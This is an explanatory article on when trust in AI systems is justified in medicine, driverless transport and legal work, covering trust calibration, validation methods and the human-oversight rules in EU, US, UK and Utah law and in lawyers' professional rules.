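# Justified trust in AI systems in healthcare, transport and law: internal checks, human oversight and external validation

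## What justified trust in an AI system means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work in which a mistake can blind or kill someone, or lose them a court case. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues a referral decision without a physician looking at the image. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. Lawyers use language models, programs that generate text, to research and draft court filings. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey that found 26% of legal professionals used such tools in 2025, nearly double the previous year's share.

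People who depend on these systems can seldom see how an output was produced, so they have to base their confidence on other evidence, such as a score the system attaches to its own answer, the maker's test results, or a study in the hospital or city where the system is used. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. The problem predates current AI systems, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from psychologists and engineers who studied autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers.

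### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust differs from reliance, which is acting on what the agent produces, and from trustworthiness, which is a property of the agent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties trustworthiness to a "contract", a stated expectation about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, so it can be trustworthy to some contracts but not others.

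Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Dr Ortiz thinks highly of it, but its results reach her after she has finished her own reading, so she never uses them. She trusts the program but does not rely on it. Dr Lind thinks it is poor, but the hospital's protocol assigns patients to wards based on its output, so he relies on it without trusting it. Neither doctor's opinion affects whether the program actually finds pneumonia in this hospital's patients.

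Lee and See took their examples from accidents and factories. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The literature on automation calls this continued reliance on a failing system misuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, which is called disuse. Disuse also harms people when the rejected tool would have detected a cancer.

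### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Lee and See described three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capability, tends to lead to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of it, tends to lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. A doctor who is about equally confident in an excellent X-ray program and a mediocre one has poor resolution, even if that confidence suits one of them. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the doctor trusts the program for pneumonia but not for rib fractures, if that matches its strengths. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops on the day the hospital switches to a new scanner.

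"Calibration" also has a statistical meaning, which can cause confusion because it describes only the model, not the user's trust in it. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, defines it as agreement between observed outcomes and the model's estimates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 10% risk of an illness, about ten should develop it. Users can still trust such a model far too much or far too little.

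Trust can also match a system's capability by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore add the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. The user may well be right, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well, because it would not fall if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes shows how much of it was warranted.

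This is a demanding standard, and trust can be useful without meeting it. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The difference matters mainly when something changes, because only trust with the right cause will change too. An international expert panel agreed in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) that medicine should promote only warranted trust. The panel defined trust in healthcare AI as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task.

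### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

Joanna Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), argues that no one can trust an AI system, because trust is a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises, and an AI system is not a person's peer. More importantly, she argues that no one should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it for accountability. They can log who wrote which code and why, document the testing, and monitor the system in use. The company can then be held liable if it cannot prove that it took this care. She points out that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people inside them are far harder to understand than any software. She also warns that companies will try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their machines.

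Annette Baier, quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), observed that Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They relied on him but did not, in that respect, trust him. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this distinction to medicine and argues that if trust requires the trusted party to have the right motives, AI systems do not seem to be proper objects of trust. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

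Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both arise where a person is vulnerable. For AI, the additional requirements include fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. One of their examples is a skin-cancer detector that performs well in testing but worse on dark skin. This example doesn't fit their argument well, because a detector that fails on dark skin is unreliable for those patients, and reliability alone is enough to describe the problem. Their case is stronger on opacity and on responsibility for a wrong diagnosis, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

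In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) argue that trust should be placed in the developer, the regulator and the hospital, which make commitments and can answer for breaking them. A clinician should rely on the output for a particular patient rather than trust it, and only as far as validation supports. They add that good grounds for trusting the institutions never justify relying on a particular output, because performance figures describe populations rather than individual patients. That last step seems too strong, since the figures behind a blood test also describe populations and doctors reasonably act on blood tests. Clinicians should still ask which population the figures came from and whether the patient resembles it.

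Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Lee and See's definition does not require the machine to have goodwill, and a reader who prefers Bryson's usage can replace "justified trust" with "justified reliance" and lose little. Bryson's claim that "we can know how likely it is to perform the task assigned" deserves more attention, because it depends on evidence that is not always available. Williams reviewed the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI and found that they repeatedly call for task-by-task error rates that no one has yet supplied.

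### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams reduces it to two measurements for a given tool and task: how often a user accepts correct output, and how often the user catches incorrect output. A single figure for trust cannot replace these two measurements.

Suppose a pneumonia program is right on 80 of 100 X-rays. Two doctors use it, and both rate their trust in it at 80 out of 100, which matches its accuracy. Each accepts 80 of its outputs and redoes the other 20 by hand.

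| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 (95%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Wrong outputs acted on | 4 | 16 |
| Correct outputs redone needlessly | 4 | 16 |

Doctor B accepts four outputs in five whether they are right or wrong, and could do as well by choosing at random. Anyone who accepts a share *p* of outputs regardless of their correctness will accept a share *p* of the correct ones and catch a share 1 − *p* of the wrong ones. These two rates add up to 1, as Doctor B's do. Doctor A's add up to 1.75, and the excess over 1 measures how well she tells correct outputs from wrong ones. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated on average, but Doctor B's trust does not vary from case to case with the program's performance.

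*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and cites recent evidence that questionnaires about trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so they provide limited evidence about radiologists or judges. Testing whether users notice wrong outputs also takes more cases as a tool becomes more accurate, since a program that is right 99% of the time produces only about one wrong output per 100 cases. Users may well miss these failures, because people tend to follow automated suggestions without looking for contrary evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

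Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrated trust to decisions that have no right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks a program for the shorter path, gets a correct answer, and is hurt in a storm because the shorter path has no shelter. The hiker needed help with a different question. Choosing a treatment or a litigation strategy is often like this. Even for narrow questions, the reference answer can be unreliable. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on 52 of them.

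The rates also measure reliance in hindsight, by whether the output turned out to be correct. Whether reliance was justified depends on the evidence the person had, or should have had, at the time. A doctor may have good reason to accept an output that turns out to be wrong, or may accept one on a whim and be right only by luck.

### Internal checks, developer testing and external validation

That evidence comes from three main sources, which people often confuse. An internal check is one that a system runs on its own output or condition while in use. Examples are a confidence score, a language model's review of its own draft, and a monitor that detects a failed sensor in a car. Developer testing is done by the system's maker, before or after release, on cases the maker chose. External validation measures the system against known outcomes, on cases that come from the setting where it is used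 and played no part in its development. Ideally, someone other than the maker does the measuring.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that confidence based on a system's past behaviour is really confidence in the evaluation. That confidence depends on three assumptions: the test cases and their labels represent the cases to come, conditions do not shift much over time, and the metric measures what the user needs. A maker's test can fail the first assumption if the maker's cases differ from the user's. For a confidence score on a live case, there is no known outcome to check the score against. Hanhart and Zohar warn that a model can return a probability of 0.94 while being systematically wrong for a group of patients or a type of camera outside its training data.

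In clinical statistics, Van Calster and colleagues define "internal validation" as validation on the same patient population that was used for development, for instance by setting aside a random part of the data as a test set. A companion guideline, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), explains that it is called internal because researchers estimate performance from the existing dataset rather than a new one. In the terms used above, internal validation is a form of developer testing and does not refer to a system checking itself.

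Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture program that reached a c-statistic of 0.78 on a randomly chosen test set. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the figure fell to 0.67, and when they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the program's apparent skill seems to have come from circumstances that accompany fractures in those hospitals. A random split could not reveal this because both parts of the data came from the same scanners.

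Published papers do not use the terms consistently. In machine learning, "validation" usually means tuning a model before the final test, and *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020) found that 58.7% of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most image-reading programs, used it only for that step. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026), an appraisal of 80 studies of AI against drug-resistant infections, found a more serious misuse. Thirty-six studies had tested their model on external data, but seven others described their evaluation as "external validation" or "independent" when they had used a random split of a single dataset. A hospital that bought a tool because of those descriptions would have been relying only on a developer's test.

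Patients, measuring instruments and habits differ between hospitals and change over time. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a single external validation study is only a snapshot. They recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, and suggest monitoring it afterwards.

### How the clinic, the road and the court differ

How much weight each source must carry depends on what a user can still do once an output arrives.

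| | Healthcare | Robotaxis | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies | Clinicians, and patients through them | Passengers, and other road users who never chose to | Lawyers, people representing themselves, judges |
| Can the user inspect the output before harm? | Yes for advisory tools, no for autonomous ones | No | Yes, for what the output contains |
| How fast do errors come to light? | Sometimes only when the disease progresses | Crashes at once; near misses perhaps only in logs | When an opponent or judge checks, or never |
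| Who bears them? | Patients | Passengers and people nearby | Clients and litigants; the signer risks sanctions |

A clinician's review of a suggestion is more valuable when the material gives the clinician a way to check it. Hanhart and Zohar draw on an ethnography by Lebovitz and colleagues of three radiology departments in one hospital. Radiologists working with chest CT scans could scroll through adjacent slices and compare earlier images, and they examined the program's claims. Those working with a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check the claims against, and they barely scrutinized them. An autonomous system such as IDx-DR issues its decision without a physician reviewing the image first. The pattern of errors also matters, because a model can miss the same kind of patient in every hospital that runs it, whereas a tired radiologist's misses are scattered.

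A robotaxi passenger has to decide whether to trust the car before getting in, because passengers cannot check its perception of the road during the ride. Their trust therefore has to be justified by evidence that other people have gathered. Bryson wrote in 2018 that after every death involving a driverless car, the world had known within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. Such openness helps later passengers decide whether to trust these cars, but it comes too late to help the person in the crash.

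Williams notes that a lawyer can examine an AI system's output before relying on it, whereas an airline pilot cannot. Courts and professional bodies have based duties to verify on this difference. Checking the output helps with what Williams calls errors of commission, which are present in the text. For example, a lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case does not exist. But nothing in the text reveals an error of omission, such as a missed controlling precedent, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to save. A litigant without a lawyer may not know how to do that research.

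## What laws and professional rules require of human oversight

Most laws and professional rules on high-stakes AI put a person in charge of overseeing the system. That person may be a doctor, a driver, a judge or whoever signs a court filing. The rules differ in what the overseer must be able to do, and they seldom require evidence that overseers catch errors in practice. Some also require less evidence about the system itself when a person can check its output.

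### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves most of its duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Makers must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

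- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

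The duty on automation bias is weaker than it may appear, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch, and it does not expressly require anyone to measure the share they do catch. A regulator could reasonably argue that no maker can claim people oversee a system "effectively" without measuring this, but the text leaves the question open. The article's most concrete rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

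Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life but doesn't set a figure. Makers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires their test data to take account of the geographical and functional setting in which the system will operate. Testing on such data comes close to external validation, but the maker still chooses the test cases. Makers of AI for courts also assess their own compliance, whereas an outside body certifies medical devices of any significant risk. The accuracy figure in a court tool's instructions could therefore come entirely from the maker's own tests.

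The Act applies unevenly to the three fields. In healthcare, it covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most diagnostic software, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as another example. Programs that sort emergency patients by urgency are on a separate list of high-risk uses.

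Articles 14 and 15 of the Act mostly do not apply to cars. Cars are instead subject to type-approval law, under which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act directly covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but not the software that drives a robotaxi.

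The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. This class does not include a law firm's research tool, even if it runs on the same model as the court's and misses the same precedent, or clerical uses such as removing names from judgments. A maker may also avoid this classification by documenting that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

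None of these high-risk duties apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include courts and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. A listed system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

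Orrick attributes the delay partly to the lack of technical standards. European standards bodies are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures companies can follow, but they missed their original deadline of April 2025. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. Without a standard, the maker of a chest X-ray program and the hospitals using it have no agreed way to test whether a radiologist can oversee it effectively.

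### Software that a clinician can check for themselves

Under US law, whether medical software is regulated as a device can depend on whether a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it. Software that meets all four criteria does not need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to go on sale.

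The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how a maker can satisfy the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users, the intended patients and the required inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of any clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data. The output should show anything unusual about the case, such as a missing or corrupted test result. These are recommendations, and makers may use another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for the software's output.

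Tools for urgent decisions generally fail this criterion because, as the FDA explains, a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that time pressure makes automation bias worse. In the FDA's examples, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside FDA oversight, but one that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours can't. Similarly, a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can fall outside it, but one for acute back pain after an injury can't.

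The boundary between urgent and non-urgent remains vague. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA has moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth, still without defining "time-critical". One of the agency's examples of permitted software estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. It is unclear how the rules treat predictions between a day and three months ahead, such as a warning that a patient may deteriorate over the next week.

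A tool that fails the fourth criterion is still allowed, but the FDA regulates it as a device and can demand evidence that it works. The law thus accepts a doctor's opportunity to review a tool's reasoning in place of a regulator's review of the evidence. That seems reasonable for a program that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline, because the doctor can check the guideline. It is less convincing for a statistical model, because the doctor can read the maker's account of its validation study but can't repeat the study, and nobody outside the company has to confirm the account before the product goes on sale.

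The criterion also concerns the opportunity to review, which busy doctors may not take. The FDA says only that developers may need to test the software with users "in some cases". A doctor who reviews the basis for three suggested treatments may learn nothing about a fourth the program left out. The guidance recognises errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software did not prompt them, but its remedy is to provide more information about the recommendations the software does make.

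### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Programs that generate free text are harder to fit into this scheme, because users can ask them almost anything and the same question can produce different answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The agency left open whether the ideas in it fit within its existing legal powers.

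The paper would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence are giving information, telling the user what to do, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports some of the paper's examples. Among functions that only give information, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

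Here the agency considers whether the overseer can actually check the output, so a maker could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. Functions that patients use directly may rate higher, because patients can't check the output.

For evidence, the paper borrows from the way medicine assesses doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision without anyone testing them on every case they might meet. The first stage would be benchmarking, a large set of tests on the finished product as configured for use. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups:

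| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted scope, expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation (such as doses), communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rephrased questions, performance across groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing when a tool has failed, stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

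A program would fail these tests on safety if it sent everyone to the emergency department, or if it sent too few people. The experts who score the answers should be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model, as should any language model used as a scorer.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. A company could test the device on past patients' records, run a silent trial alongside real care with the device's outputs hidden from clinicians, have trained actors play patients, or have clinicians judge how the device handles real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and might randomly assign them to the device. Not every device would need a prospective study. In the terms used for other AI systems, the benchmarks are mostly developer testing. A silent trial in the hospitals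 that will use the device comes much closer to external validation, because it tests the device on their patients and records without letting its errors affect care.

The FDA has not decided how much of this each device would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not match regions of the grid to levels of evidence. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation specialist, regards the two stages as new names for the familiar steps of verification and validation. In her view, a more basic gap is that the FDA's paper does not explain how a company should define acceptable performance for a product whose outputs vary.

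The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch is a snapshot of one version, that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted, and that studies before launch can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to these companies, so it has a financial interest in what the FDA decides. Its point about snapshots is right and matches what clinical statisticians conclude about single validation studies. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected patients, and only if someone learns the correct answer for the monitored cases. Rerunning the original benchmark will not reveal that a new clinic's patients differ from the test cases. Lenz adds that the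 FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

### Who answers for a clinical error

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Many were about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

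In 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. In late October 2026, it proposed a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays if a patient sues. A vendor with a strong bargaining position can use these clauses to pass the cost of its product's errors to a hospital that had no means of detecting them.

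The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It objects to the word "competency", which might suggest that a program has general ability when it has only passed tests on particular tasks. It argues that a device's risk rating should reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors. If the FDA lowered the rating merely because a reviewer exists, the company would need less evidence and the reviewer would become the obvious person to blame.

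The FDA can't settle this dispute alone, since state law governs malpractice and most product liability, but it can influence the outcome by deciding what companies must measure and disclose. A doctor who knows that a tool misses one stroke in twenty can decide whether to use it, and a court can decide whether that choice was careless. Without that figure, the duty to supervise makes the doctor responsible for a risk that only the company can estimate.

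### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Utah has tried reducing human oversight as experience with an AI grows. One company's AI was already renewing prescriptions there for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

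This function would rate high for independence and low for consequences on the FDA's proposed grid. The limited list of drugs probably protects patients more than any of the reviews, because the wrong acne cream seldom causes serious harm.

Even if physicians find no errors during a stage, the results can only put an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose that each patient gets one prescription and the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100. The true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing 100 correct prescriptions in a row (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.05). After 500 correct prescriptions, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

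In the first stage, a physician who spots a mistake prevents it, but in the second, the patient may already have bought the cream by the time a physician reviews the prescription. In the third stage, rare errors can go unnoticed for a long time. If the service issues 200 prescriptions a week, one of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 chosen at random, the wrong one will be among the 20 only about one week in ten.

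Reviews like these also compare the AI's output with a physician's opinion of the same information. They don't show whether the patient's skin improved or whether the rash was acne in the first place. To find that out, the clinic would have to follow patients up. If oversight is to loosen because of evidence and not just the passage of time, the state needs to decide in advance how many errors would stop the next stage.

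Physicians' organisations are wary of evaluating such systems while they are already treating patients. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes an op-ed on Utah's autonomous prescribing, in which Dr Whyte of the AMA wrote that physicians must trust that "these systems have been rigorously evaluated" before they enter patient care. The staged design partly answers this objection. In the first stage the physician in effect remains the prescriber, so the AI is tested on real patients at little extra risk to them. The objection is stronger for the later stages, and for extending the approach to drugs for which a single mistake can be fatal.

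### From the driver to the company

Rules for automated vehicles depend on how much of the driving the system does. Most regulators use the levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. From level 3 upwards, the system drives the vehicle, but at levels 3 and 4 only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for.

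| Level | What the system does | Who has to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Helps with steering, speed or both | The driver, all the time |
| 3 | Drives within its domain, and asks a person to take over when it reaches a limit | Nobody continuously, but a person must be ready to respond |
| 4 | Drives within its domain, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails | Nobody in the vehicle |
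| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nobody in the vehicle |

At the lower levels of automation, regulators have started to require cars to monitor the driver. UN Regulation 171, which covers level 2 driver assistance, requires the system to detect when drivers stop paying attention and to warn them with increasing urgency. UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop safely. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, except in an emergency. Both regulations require manufacturers to design for driver inattention, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of their own bias.

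When a vehicle has no driver, the law must make someone else responsible for how it drives. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle requires a person who can take over, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drove itself, but must respond when it signals for help. Journeys without such a person require a licensed operator.

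The British Act also sets a standard for how safely vehicles perform in use. The government must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and must monitor their performance on the road. How demanding the standard is depends on the detail of the principles, because careful drivers have so few serious crashes that it takes a great many miles to compare vehicles with them. The government aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, but announced in June 2025 that companies could pilot passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026.

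The United Nations working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft global regulation in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. Instead of relying on an attentive driver, the draft places duties on the manufacturer. A manufacturer would need a company-wide safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. It would also have to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. Under the treaty that governs these regulations, a rule adopted in June can't take effect before the following January, and each country decides whether to apply it.

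The United States relies more on action after cars are sold. No federal agency approves a car before sale. Instead, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. A vehicle that lacks required equipment such as a steering wheel may need an exemption, and the standard exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a system and force a recall. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, although it narrowed this requirement in 2025. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and some, including California, require permits.

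Bryson's argument that people should be able to hold the makers of AI systems to account fits both approaches. The American approach lets a new service start sooner and yields real crash data, but the first passengers travel without an independent check that the software drives safely. The British approach requires approval first, which can protect those passengers only if the evidence behind the approval is good. Both regulators look for evidence about the vehicle because there is no longer a driver whose attention could substitute for that evidence.

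### Rules for lawyers and courts

In legal work, by contrast, the main safeguard is still a human signature. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do, and must verify the output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. The opinion is advisory and binds lawyers only to the extent that state rules and courts adopt the same duties.

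It allows less checking if earlier testing gives a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts could first read a few of the contracts in full and compare them with the tool's summaries. If those summaries were accurate, the lawyer could skip reading the rest in full. This small external validation on the lawyer's own documents is a good idea, but it has the same limits as the first 100 patients in Utah. If a lawyer finds no errors in 20 contracts, the tool could still be wrong about one in seven.

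New York's court system adopted Part 161 in March 2026, effective 1 June. It permits AI and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. As Williams explains, users under that rule must understand each tool's capabilities and limitations, carefully review filings made with AI, and independently ensure that they contain no invented cases or statutes. By signing a filing, they certify that they did so, and the court may sanction them if they did not. The same requirements apply to people who represent themselves.

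A separate policy for New York's judges and court staff describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce false citations and analysis. The court system also keeps a list of approved tools. Approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, but a judge could easily assume it also means the tool suits a particular task.

In a trial, the jury may hear a program's output without being able to question anyone about it. A federal committee has proposed Rule of Evidence 707 for output that a party offers without an expert witness. If an expert would have had to prove that the same conclusion was reliable, the output would have to meet the same standard. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the methods were reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple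 scientific instruments.

The draft note to the rule directs judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. Of the legal instruments described here, this comes closest to requiring external validation before someone relies on a particular output. The public comment period closed in February 2026, and the rule can't take effect before 1 December 2027. It still needs the approval of the federal judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. It also would not apply to the larger number of cases in which a lawyer uses AI to write an argument, because an argument is not evidence.

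### Williams on procedure in place of evidence

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that lawyers lack more than the error rates New York's rules call for. To decide how closely to check a tool, a lawyer also needs to know how serious its failures are and how likely someone is to notice them in time. Existing studies measure error rates for a few products at one point in time, but not severity or the chance of detection. Institutions that can't find this evidence rely instead on training, written policies, checklists and instructions to review everything.

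These measures are attractive because they are easy to audit, but an auditor learns only that a review took place. Williams describes a law firm whose policy required independent verification of AI output, but whose lawyer still filed invented material. Legal aid organisations are told to establish their own error rates, although they have few staff and no agreed method. The results of each small test stay private, so the next organisation has to start again.

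A lawyer's own experience may not help much either. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from many long ones. Later she uses a tool tuned to one state's law for a filing in another state. Each task looks similar to the last, but the error rate may be quite different. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used for.

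The best reply is that procedure can prevent harm without measuring the tool. A lawyer can look up every cited case without knowing how often the tool invents cases, and Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software. Having to sign also gives the lawyer a reason to check. Filings arrive every day, so courts can't wait years for research, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time a study appears.

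This reply works for invented cases. It is much weaker for a real case that the tool describes wrongly, because detecting the error takes careful reading, and it doesn't work for a missed precedent. A rule to "carefully review" gives lawyers no guidance about where to spend limited time. So the duty to check citations is justified as it stands, but the duty to understand a tool's limitations requires information that most lawyers can't get.

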